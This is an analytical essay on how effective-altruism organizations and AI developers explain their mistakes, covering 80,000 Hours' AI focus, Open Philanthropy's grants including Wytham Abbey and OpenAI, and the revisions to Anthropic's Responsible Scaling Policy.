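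80,000 Hours responded with a podcast episode about doubts over the movement's focus on AI and with broader lists of problems and careers. It decided against simply announcing that most people in effective altruism should not work on AI. Years earlier, it had published a similar correction about earning to give, and readers took it further than intended.

In its 2014–2015 entry on that earlier problem, 80,000 Hours explained that it had been hard to avoid a close association with earning to give because the idea was memorable and the press loved it. It admitted that it could have done much more to correct the impression, but it did not mention that it had given the press the story. In a podcast that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, co-founder Benjamin Todd recalled that the team had copied a publicity campaign from Giving What We Can and pitched the claim that bankers could do more good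 than doctors or charity workers if they donated enough. He remembered an early poster with a doctor, a banker and the question of who had more impact.

Todd also said that the idea was never the whole message. He gave the second half of the group's first talk, which covered research, policy and other routes that might do even more good, but "no one remembered" it. He was speaking more than ten years later and was unsure of some details. Still, if his account is right, the press loved an idea that 80,000 Hours had chosen to offer it, so 80,000 Hours was more responsible for the association than the entry suggests.

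In July 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote in a note added to the AI entry that it no longer thought it was exaggerating its focus on AI, and that its recent content had more likely underemphasized how important it considered the problem. It thought it might have overcorrected, a risk it had tried to avoid, and that its staff might also have become more worried about AI while the website stayed much the same.

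In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate its new work on the transition to AGI, which it thought companies could plausibly develop by 2030. It would keep its old material online but do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. By August 2026, it listed its AI guide ahead of its general career guide.

The 2017–2019 entry still describes a mistake, although its heading is out of date. In the heading, 80,000 Hours writes that readers thought it was more focused on AI "than we actually are". The underlying error was misleading readers about its views, and a later change in those views does not make the earlier impression accurate. Someone who could have done excellent work on preventing pandemics may have given up on its advice because they thought it was interested only in AI.

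Excusing the error because AI later became more urgent would be a mild case of outcome bias. Readers who overestimated the organization's interest in AI may have ended up in careers it would now recommend, but that would be partly luck. A better defence is that readers were not far wrong. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and the poll measured only how strongly it preferred AI to other causes. Readers' impression has since become accurate, largely because 80,000 Hours moved towards it.

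The more important question now is whether 80,000 Hours turned to AI too late. In its 2025 announcement, it mainly explained the change by saying that AGI by 2030 was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, a reason external to the organization. But it also thanked people in effective altruism for pressing it to check whether its plans matched its beliefs about when AGI would arrive. In a reply to a critic, a staff member wrote that the website did not fully reflect the urgency they thought was warranted. 80,000 Hours had noticed a similar problem in July 2022, more than two and a half years before the change.

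The delay may have been a mistake of omission, but the evidence is incomplete. 80,000 Hours was already steering its one-on-one advice towards people interested in AI, and a broad audience has value if forecasts about AI turn out wrong. One critic commenting on the announcement thought 80,000 Hours had recently given more prominence to factory farming and war between great powers, and that this was the right direction. 80,000 Hours doesn't describe the delay as an error in the announcement or on its mistakes page.

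Staff were more open about how the new strategy itself could fail. 80,000 Hours called it a bet that might not succeed, but the right choice "ex ante and in expectation". Chana Messinger, who had just joined the staff, said it could prove to be a mistake if it drove away part of the audience, rested on a wrong view of the size of the risk from AI or of other problems, or damaged the effective altruism community in the long run. These statements will be useful later because staff made them before knowing the result.

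80,000 Hours' forecast that AGI is "plausible" by 2030 would be more useful with a number, because "plausible" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. If AGI has not arrived by then, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was good. A commenter, untanglerfish, proposed that 80,000 Hours commit to returning to its broader work if investment in AI fell below a stated level, or if models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours said only that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong.

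Others argued about what the change meant for advice on doing good in general. One critic thought 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring that the comparison of causes was finished. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that every organization has to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. Jess Binksmith, also of 80,000 Hours, hoped that an explicit focus on AGI would make the website clearer about what the organization considered most pressing. That clarity would remove the original cause of the 2020 entry, even if the new strategy turns out to be wrong.

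### What other lists leave in and out

80,000 Hours sets no minimum size for the mistakes it lists. It also includes things it does not consider mistakes, such as the Typeform breach and a year of slow growth in its most valuable plan changes. Other lists have narrower or more unusual rules about what to include.

| List | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | A selection from its own reviews | No stated rule |
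| Centre for Effective Altruism | Mainly mistakes that affected outsiders | Most inefficiencies; perhaps some early mistakes |
| GiveWell | Mistakes it considers preventable | Missteps that mainly slowed its own work or growth |
| Sentience Institute | Also errors that more effort might not have prevented | A few entries, to protect privacy |
| Astral Codex Ten | Being fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post | Small errors and failed predictions |

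These rules make simple counts of mistakes misleading. GiveWell's rule would probably exclude the newsletter, the Bay Area move and the missed hiring target, because each mainly harmed 80,000 Hours itself. An earlier version of GiveWell's list also put major issues under their own heading, which helped readers find them. 80,000 Hours gives the Bankman-Fried entry the same kind of heading as its entry on book giveaway errors.

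The Sentience Institute's rule includes cases that are closer to bad luck. The institute had saved more than a year's expenses in case a large funder collapsed, as FTX did in 2022. Some of the donors who then offered emergency money preferred organizations with smaller reserves, so the savings were "more of a downside" than the institute expected. Keeping a reserve was sensible, and the institute could hardly have predicted how those donors would choose. 80,000 Hours had too little money that year because it had underestimated its spending, and it raised $1.25 million to make up the difference.

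Including hard-to-avoid errors gives a fuller picture of what went wrong, but also mixes bad outcomes with bad decisions. Many of the institute's other entries are minor. It regrets not thanking one donor promptly, and thinks a talk would have appeared in more searches with the word "vegan" in its title. A long list of this kind may reflect close scrutiny by staff more than poor work.

Unlike 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism begins with underlying problems. It says that running too many projects and changing leaders too often contributed to many of the individual failures it then lists. At the start of 2019, for example, 20 staff were running conferences, two grant programmes, an online forum and several other services. A reader can then see late payments and broken promises as results of the same decision to do too much.

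80,000 Hours could have drawn similar connections. Between 2014 and 2020, it reported that readers had misunderstood its views on earning to give, whether someone else would take a job that a reader turned down, gaining general career skills, talent shortages, jobs outside effective altruism, and AI. It treated these mainly as separate problems. In 2017 it did suggest a common cause, writing that misunderstanding was to some extent unavoidable when spreading complex ideas to a mass audience. The following year it pointed out that two full-time staff could not keep hundreds of old pages up to date. The second explanation is more useful because the organization could act on it by hiring more writers or deleting more pages.

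The Centre is also franker about dishonesty in its list. In 2016 its staff promoted a conference with false deadlines and sent emails in the names of people who had not checked the contents. The Centre now calls those messages "dishonest". This is a clear exception to the expectation that organizations admit failures of competence more readily than failures of integrity. But the Centre adds that the people involved have left, which makes the admission easier for its present leaders.

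### Small entries and large omissions

A sceptic could argue that a long list of small errors makes the organization look more candid than it is. Anyone reading about 70 unanswered emails or $5,000 of unnecessary web hosting may assume that staff would have mentioned anything worse. They may also stop reading before noticing that nobody has explained a much larger decision. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because small errors are less painful to write about.

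One defence of 80,000 Hours is that an organization can usually verify its small errors. It knows how many emails went unanswered and how much it spent on hosting, but it cannot easily find out how many people avoided a good career because of a misleading article, or whether the research in the biology case will ever contribute to a weapon. If it published only errors whose size and cause it could establish, the list would contain many small ones. Small errors can also reveal weaknesses that later cause more serious trouble, as when an overstretched employee makes a hasty decision.

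The defence explains why small entries tend to be more precise, but it does not justify leaving out large ones. An organization can describe an important decision and admit that it does not know how much harm it did, as 80,000 Hours did with the biology advice. Large errors are also not always hard to verify. 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact by a factor of about two, and Cotra discovered this by asking people more detailed questions.

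To judge whether the page leaves out large mistakes, outsiders also need to compare it with other sources. 80,000 Hours included several problems that critics had already raised on the Effective Altruism Forum, and conceded that one of the critics was right. This is some evidence against the idea that it lists only harmless errors, although it would have gained little by ignoring criticism that its readers had already seen. The missing information about Bankman-Fried's donations and the lack of any verdict on the timing of the AI strategy are some evidence for that idea. But the strategy dates from after the page's last update, so its absence from the page shows only that 80,000 Hours had stopped adding to the list.

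A link to outside criticism would help readers find what the staff had missed or preferred not to discuss. The Centre for Effective Altruism ends its list with a link to a critic's long September 2022 assessment of its work, and Giving What We Can advises readers to look at what it has produced instead of relying on its own account. Neither step guarantees a complete list, but both make it easier to check the entries and find omissions.

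## How Coefficient Giving explains late and regretted grants

Coefficient Giving admits its mistakes most fully in the annual reviews and letters by its chief executive, Alexander Berger. The results of its grants depend largely on what other people do with the money, and it told readers years ago to expect many failures.

### Failures announced in advance

The organization, then called Open Philanthropy, made its case for hits-based giving in a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky. He was willing to fund work that was "more than 90% likely to fail" if success would do enough good. He compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. He considered them equally promising because each would prevent 500 deaths on average.

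The comparison depends on estimating the small probability accurately. If the true chance is 5%, the risky grant does only half as much good on average as the safe one. The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* adds that the organization suspects its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants.

In January 2023, Holden Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his job was to find ten things to do and have "nine of them fail embarrassingly" in case the tenth made up for the rest (*Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*). He was being honest about the risk, and he announced it before anyone knew the results. But he also gave the organization an excuse for almost any failure, because a funder with poor judgment could say the same about nine bad grants.

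A high chance of failure doesn't excuse every failed grant, because Karnofsky also set standards for how staff should decide. He wanted them to look for the best arguments against a grant, consider how much damage it could do if it were misguided, and be open about their doubts. By those standards, a failed grant can still be a mistake if staff ignored an obvious objection.

Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether staff met those standards. Karnofsky did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Staff argued for grants in internal documents, which other employees then adapted for the public. He feared that staff would otherwise avoid good ideas that were hard to explain. That worry is sensible, but this practice keeps the best evidence of what the funder knew inside the organization.

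Counting the successes would help. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) later proposed a study to count them and offered $1,500 for it. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to produce a disproportionate share of the good, but it doesn't say how many fall into each group. Still, this is a stricter standard than Karnofsky's, because a funder that expects many grants to go roughly as predicted cannot explain a long run of failures as a result of its approach.

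Karnofsky also preferred to support strong leaders with few or no conditions. Inside Philanthropy's *What Is “Risk” in Philanthropy* raises the question of whether funders who trust their grantees this way are avoiding responsibility for oversight. A funder can reasonably leave the plan to people who know the field better, but it is still responsible for choosing them.

### Wytham Abbey

Berger's most personal admission concerns Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that Open Philanthropy helped pay for as a venue for people working on global catastrophic risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics. It was meant to save the money and effort of hosting workshops and conferences elsewhere. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) distinguished two possible criticisms of the grant and accepted only one.

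Berger rejected the criticism that the house was no longer worth the money. Open Philanthropy had agreed to the grant while FTX was promising huge sums to the same field, which made money look abundant and lowered the standard for grants. When FTX collapsed, the standard rose and the grant no longer met it. He thought that if all of a funder's past grants still looked good after half the expected money disappeared, the funder must have been too cautious before.

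This is a sound argument against outcome bias. In a hypothetical example, a funder scores grants by how much good they do per dollar and funds anything above 10. It makes a grant that scores 12. A large partner then collapses, leaving better projects without money, so the funder raises its minimum to 15. The funder would now reject the grant, even though making it was the right decision at the time.

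The argument assumes that the funder was right to count on its partner's money. If it should have expected a 20% chance of the collapse, its minimum score should have been about 11 (80% of 10 plus 20% of 15), which would still have allowed a grant scoring 12 but not one scoring 10.5. Berger does not discuss how likely a collapse should have seemed. Open Philanthropy did limit its possible loss by agreeing in advance that it could ask the owner, Effective Ventures, to sell the house if it proved poor value. It had done so by the time of the review.

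Berger accepted the criticism that he should have objected to the grant. He was co-chief executive at the time and saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself, so he thought it was not his place to stop it. He missed how easily people could mock an "effective altruist castle", and how the mockery would hurt people and organizations that had nothing to do with the grant.

This looks like a mistake given what was known at the time. The collapse of FTX was hard to foresee, but anyone could have seen that a manor house might look bad for a movement that asks people to give away their money. When Berger thought about reputation, he considered only his own organization's. That would have been a flaw in his reasoning even if the press had never noticed the house.

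Berger blamed himself rather than Karnofsky, the other co-chief executive, who had left by the time of the review. This also goes against the expectation that leaders blame their predecessors. But the fault he admitted was failing to stop a decision other people had made, and he did not explain how the people who proposed and approved the grant had considered how it would look.

### When every delay seemed reasonable

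Berger's account of lead poisoning is about a mistake of omission. About half of children in low- and middle-income countries have blood lead levels above the threshold at which the World Health Organization recommends action. Open Philanthropy had seen lead as a possible area for grants since 2019, and a report it commissioned came out in 2021. It took another two and a half years to start working on the problem in earnest, and made only three lead-related grants in the meantime.

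Berger wrote that each decision to wait "seemed reasonable" in isolation but that together they caused a "painfully long delay". He called this understandable, "but we think it's a mistake nonetheless". Reasonable decisions could have added up to a mistake if staff judged each delay separately and nobody considered the total.

Waiting also becomes harder to justify as a funder learns more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a six-month delay loses $5 million worth of good and that avoiding a bad programme saves $20 million. A first study with a 40% chance of showing that the programme is bad is worth $8 million on average, so the funder should wait for it. A later study with only a 10% chance of doing so is worth $2 million, so the funder should start without it. Berger similarly thought that Open Philanthropy should have acted faster "especially at the later stages".

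He was partly criticizing himself, since he had overseen the organization's global health side for much of this period. The organization had also begun to fix the problem he described. In 2024 it launched a fund that raised $104 million from several donors to reduce lead exposure. This fits the pattern of admitting errors once a solution is under way, though the fit alone proves little.

In the same review, Berger said he thought Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on global catastrophic risks. He explained this partly by the field having few experienced professionals because other funders had neglected it, but said the organization should still have hired more aggressively. He expected it to catch up on staff numbers during 2024 but worried about a lack of senior people. A year later, he gave that shortage as one reason for another delay.

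### Too little money for technical AI safety

In March 2025, Berger reported in Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 that it had committed about $50 million that year to technical AI safety research (work on making AI systems themselves safer, as opposed to work on laws or public debate). He thought spending was "too slow" and that the organization should have expanded earlier. He blamed difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. He added that the organization had been slow to recognize that AI progress was making this research more worthwhile.

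Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new team to make these grants, had given a similar account on the Effective Altruism Forum. Favaloro agreed with a critic that too few grantmakers had held back the work, but said staff had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Most of these causes are partly internal to the organization and partly external.

| Cause given | Internal part | External part |
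|---|---|---|
| Difficulty hiring senior staff | When to start recruiting, and how much to pay | Few experienced candidates; competition from AI companies |
| Disappointing results from earlier grants | Which projects it had chosen | The difficulty of the research |
| Slow to see that AI progress had changed the value of the work | The organization's own judgment | None given |
| Few excellent projects ready for money | How actively it looked for them and encouraged new ones | The size of the field |

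Open Philanthropy did have difficulty hiring. It looked for a senior outsider with long experience in technical AI safety but found none, so Favaloro took over the grants in late 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) mentions that some recruits could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. The organization cannot change those salaries, but it sets its own, and Berger was considering raising them.

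The new team then published a detailed request for proposals and changed its approval process to move faster. Spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 (presumably a more exact figure for the earlier "roughly $50 million") to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. This increase is some evidence about the shortage of projects, because an organization that more than tripled its spending in a year had probably been missing good projects before.

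The field had grown, better AI models had made more experiments possible, and the team may have accepted weaker proposals, so this is not proof. But asking for proposals can itself produce projects, because researchers have little reason to plan work that nobody seems likely to fund. Berger wrote in the 2026 letter that many of the organization's best grants existed only because staff had first recruited a founder or effectively built the grantee. If so, the funder is partly responsible for a shortage of projects ready to fund.

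Berger's explanation that earlier results were disappointing is the hardest to check, because he named no grants and gave no measure of success. If earlier research had produced little, caution was reasonable at first but became a mistake when the reasons for the poor results no longer applied. Berger said the organization changed its view in early 2025, when it saw that better AI systems were making practical safety experiments easier and that money and talent were now the main shortages. He did not say which evidence it should have noticed sooner, so readers can't tell whether the delay was six months or three years.

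The higher spending corrects the mistake Berger admitted, but it doesn't show that the new grants are good. He acknowledged in March 2025 that it "remains to be seen" how the expansion would turn out.

In the same review, he also admitted that for several years no one on the staff was clearly responsible for grants to improve security at AI companies. Open Philanthropy had recognized early that these companies needed better security, for example to stop thieves from copying their models. The failure was internal and didn't involve disagreement about the evidence, since everyone could agree that the work was important while assuming that someone else would do it.

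### Who provoked the opposition to AI safety policy?

Berger was more tentative about the political setbacks of 2024. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to assess the risks of their systems, and a well-organized lobby formed against safety regulation. Berger found it hard to say how much of the opposition was "structurally inevitable". Some resistance was easy to explain, because AI was becoming more valuable and had not yet caused large public harms. But he had not predicted so much of it, and he wondered whether there had been "avoidable oversteps from safety advocates".

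He gave two examples in a footnote. The original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilized some thoughtful and influential opponents. He thought safety advocates might also have avoided a damaging conflict with supporters of open-source AI, who want developers to release their models for anyone to use and modify.

Unlike the resistance from companies with money at stake, the oversteps came from within the AI safety movement. Berger attributed them to "safety advocates" without saying whether Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders, had contributed. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy had listed a widely reported statement on extinction risk by one of its grantees, the Center for AI Safety, among the developments in which its funding had played a "sometimes modest" role. It also noted that other grantees had contributed to the UK's AI Safety Summit and a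 US executive order. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying affiliate later co-sponsored the California bill.

A funder that takes some credit for its grantees' influence should accept some responsibility when the same movement provokes a backlash, but how much depends on what it did. Paying for a group's research does not mean approving all its campaigns, and Berger had stressed that the grantees disagreed profoundly among themselves. Berger did not discuss whether Open Philanthropy's staff saw the bill's first draft, raised objections, or encouraged the advocates to press ahead. A reader would need to know this to judge whether Open Philanthropy made a mistake given what it knew at the time.

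He had also reported in March 2024 that some people accused Open Philanthropy of having too much influence over AI policy. Open Philanthropy's prominence may therefore have strengthened the opposition, even if its grantees had made no mistakes. He did not return to that possibility when he discussed the backlash a year later.

*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen's essay introducing the organization's AI work, gives a shorter explanation. It attributes the "new and well-financed opposition" to the growing economic importance of AI and does not mention oversteps. The explanation is only a sentence in brackets, and an introduction need not examine every cause. But the next part of the series argues that the field needs more donors, who would want to know whether their money might provoke a similar reaction.

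### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it had recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have much more influence over what happened than groups working only to reduce risk.

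Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy's view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two most suitable laboratories for such a partnership rested largely on its technical advisers' opinions. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had helped form that view.

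Karnofsky had defended such relationships in his 2016 essay. He argued that the people who best understood an unusual idea would often be friends, and that excluding them could make the organization miss its best grants. He proposed safeguards, such as disclosing ties to decision-makers and seeking advice from staff who had none. In August 2017, however, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it worked with, so readers can no longer expect information that would help them take the risk of bias in later grants into account.

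#### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky defended the grant in his interview with Patel, ten months before OpenAI's board crisis. He accepted that, other things being equal, faster AI progress was bad because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company might have taken its place. He also pointed out that the grant had bought a role in OpenAI's early decisions, so its value was a separate question from whether OpenAI was good for the world. His overall verdict is contradictory in the transcript, but he probably meant that this was one of the better grants.

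He described an avoidable error as entering a field based on a mistaken theory that "a little bit more homework" would have corrected. This is close to the definition of an ex ante mistake. But most of what he said about OpenAI concerned the result rather than how carefully Open Philanthropy had made the decision.

#### The critics' case

Critics on effective altruism forums have attacked both the decision and the result. They argue that Open Philanthropy should have expected OpenAI to put its technology ahead of safety, because organizations rarely turn down great wealth and power. The danger was less obvious in 2017 because OpenAI was still a nonprofit, but its aim of building extremely powerful AI was already public.

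Critics say the grant made OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people worried about AI to work there. One critic also argued that the money itself mattered. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy equaled nearly a third of its spending at the time.

The critics mainly cite what happened to the board as evidence that the influence was worth little. Karnofsky left it in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and Toner left.

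A defender of the grant replied that, while Altman was out, prediction markets had given a substantial chance that he would stay out. If he had, many critics might now be praising the influence Open Philanthropy bought. The board may also have handled the dismissal badly, which would be a mistake made in 2023, not 2017. Another participant thought the grant was reasonable and that the real error was failing to protect the board seat afterwards.

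The grant's effect on the pace of AI is even harder to judge. Another defender thought that people with motives like Open Philanthropy's had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, although most of them were not there because of the grant. If the grant was responsible for 5% of that effect, it reduced preparation time by between nine days and eight weeks. Nobody has measured how much the grant increased attention to safety at OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the increase was worth the lost time.

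#### The decision and the result

The decision to fund OpenAI was more defensible than critics who judge it by the events of 2023 allow. A board seat at one of the few leading laboratories was rare, and Open Philanthropy explained before it knew the outcome why it valued the seat more than the research its money would fund. One critic calculated that the $30 million could instead have supported an organization of MIRI's 2017 size for about a decade. Open Philanthropy had considered why OpenAI should get so much more than groups devoted to reducing risk, and concluded that such groups would have less influence if AI arrived soon.

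The weakest part of Open Philanthropy's published reasoning is its failure to mention that the grant might speed up dangerous AI, the main harm Karnofsky acknowledged in 2023. It even wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial without the partnership. Karnofsky had told staff in 2016 to consider how much damage a misguided project could do, so by his own standard the organization should have addressed this risk. Staff may have discussed it privately, since the organization said it could not share all its thinking about the size of the grant. Based on what it published, though, the omission was a flaw in 2017, regardless of what OpenAI did later.

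To judge the grant, Open Philanthropy also planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did and whether the two organizations still agreed about the main risks. It intended to review the grant informally each year and in more depth after three years, but did not promise to publish the results. Detailed answers to those questions would help readers more than Karnofsky's general verdict, because they could show what he had achieved on the board before anyone knew how the 2023 crisis would end.

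#### Jaan Tallinn's doubts

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made a similar bet with his own money. He invested early in DeepMind, sat on its board, and later invested in Anthropic. He has said he wanted to have a voice in these companies and take the place of other investors. In 2023 Semafor reported in a headline that he had invested in hot AI startups "but thinks he failed".

In an online comment, Tallinn rejected the idea that AI would have advanced much more slowly without his money. But he called the criticism of him fair under a decision theory in which people should choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. If 50 investors each invest because staying out alone may change nothing, together they can change a great deal. He noted that his policy resembled that of Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder and another early investor in Anthropic.

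Tallinn thus questioned the rule behind his decisions as well as their results. The same objection applies to buying a board seat, since any funder who wants influence over a laboratory can say that it would find the money elsewhere. Tallinn can raise this objection more easily because he does not need to persuade donors that he spends their money well, although he has his own reputation and investments to consider.

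### Do the successes get the same scrutiny?

Berger has been much more confident about the early AI grants as a whole. In March 2025 he recalled Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, by which the organization meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He said the forecast and the organization's early work to build the field seemed "very prescient in hindsight". He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the early bets had "aged really well and look quite prescient".

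The forecast has until 2036 to come true, so it is too early to score it. If transformative AI arrives by then, Karnofsky's forecast will have given it ten times the probability that a 1% forecast did, but only a fifth of what a 50% forecast did. Berger and Oehlsen describe some of the organization's early views as "accurate or even conservative". Berger can already fairly claim that his colleagues took AI seriously in 2015, when few other philanthropists did.

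An organization can be right about the importance of AI and still choose poor grants. Berger called the early work prescient, but in the same review he explained that the organization had held back on technical safety partly because its past grants there had been disappointing. These statements can both be true, because he was praising the effort to build a field, such as training researchers, and some of the research itself may still have achieved little. But the phrase "early bets" could cover both field-building and research, as well as the $30 million for OpenAI, and a reader of the interview would not know that some of those bets had disappointed.

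Berger gives some credit to luck and to other people. He wrote in the 2026 letter that many of the most important AI grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". In 2019 the organization gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now trains about 100 people at a time. Berger also said that a scientist who helped invent a malaria vaccine deserved much more credit than the organization did for later funding the vaccine's trials.

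These remarks suggest that he doesn't attribute every success to his organization's skill. He also disclosed that his wife works at MATS. The letter doesn't estimate what would have happened without the grants. MATS might have found another funder, or its students might have entered the field anyway. A fair comparison would also include similar small grants from 2019 that achieved nothing, since even a funder with poor judgment can find a success to describe if it makes enough grants.

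In its current explanation of hits-based giving, Coefficient Giving describes three successes in detail, including its support for the biochemist David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize, and explains why each seemed promising when others were doubtful. It covers its disappointments in a few sentences. Research on altering mosquitoes to fight malaria has not yet saved lives, governments did not approve most of the pandemic funding that its grantees wanted, and some science projects stalled. Coefficient Giving says such disappointments come with aiming high, but does not say whether it made any mistakes in choosing these projects. None of the examples is an AI safety grant.

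Coefficient Giving has a growing reason to emphasize its foresight about AI, because a reputation for having been right early could attract new donations. Smith reports that planned share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an estimated $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and that the organization is a favourite of Anthropic's executives. The claim is therefore worth checking, though Berger may sincerely believe it.

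He has been more critical of his own foresight. At first he doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In the 2026 letter, he wrote that people who expected human-level AI soon had predicted much more accurately than he had. At the start of each of the last few years, he had on some level expected AI progress to slow, and it had not. He gave no figures for his earlier expectations, so readers can't tell how wrong he was.

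That admission may also help explain the slow spending on technical safety. Berger had led the whole organization since July 2023, and expecting progress to slow would have given him less reason to hurry. He described his error and the organization's slow start in the same letter but did not say whether the error contributed to the delay.

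## How AI developers and research teams explain reversals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, and in February 2026 it withdrew that promise. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind research team gave lower priority to a method it had helped popularize. Both explained their decisions publicly. Outsiders can repeat the DeepMind team's experiments, but much of Anthropic's case depends on what would have happened if it had kept the promise.

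### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on those that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at level 2. Level 3 would require much tighter security and stronger protection against misuse. Anthropic planned to define level 4 before it trained any level 3 model.

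Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the requirements for their safety level. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and it expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints".

The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. Competition was not a valid reason, and in a footnote on how to measure a model's risk, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

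Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a wider exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards and put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Otherwise, Anthropic would still pause training if a new model needed level 3 security that was not ready.

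In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards. The same month, it changed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic argued that so few employees could do this that the change hardly affected the relevant risks. That may be right, but the timing raises the question of whether the standard was too hard to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work on the policy, later wrote that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

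### What version 3.0 dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

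Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could greatly speed up AI research, in two cases. If it is clearly ahead in building one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for.

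In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade itself against them.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) named three problems in its official announcement. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

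The second problem was that governments had moved slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. As an example, Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers its top level of security "currently not possible". That level is stricter than what Anthropic generally recommends in its new policy, which is security roughly at RAND's next level down, even for the most advanced threshold.

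Anthropic also listed successes of the old policy. It said the policy had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months.

Karnofsky (2026) gave a more self-critical account the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was speaking for himself, but he had led the drafting and had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He wrote that the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws, not to respond to a sudden rise in risk or a recent disappointment with politics.

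One flaw was that the old policy's goals were based on what would make the risk low, without considering what a company could achieve. The early goals still worked well, because protecting models against certain kinds of misuse was hard but possible. The later goals seemed so unreachable that staff had to choose between small improvements and desperate attempts that were unlikely to succeed.

Another flaw was that declaring a model dangerous could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result.

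Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

| Reason | Main kind | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous | Misjudgment | Anthropic already knew in 2023 that such tests were immature |
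| Some goals were out of reach | Misjudgment | Anthropic also blames the lack of collective action |
| A compulsory pause put pressure on risk assessments | Misjudgment | No published example of a distorted assessment |
| Governments did little | Changed circumstances | Partly a misjudgment if Anthropic had expected too much of them |
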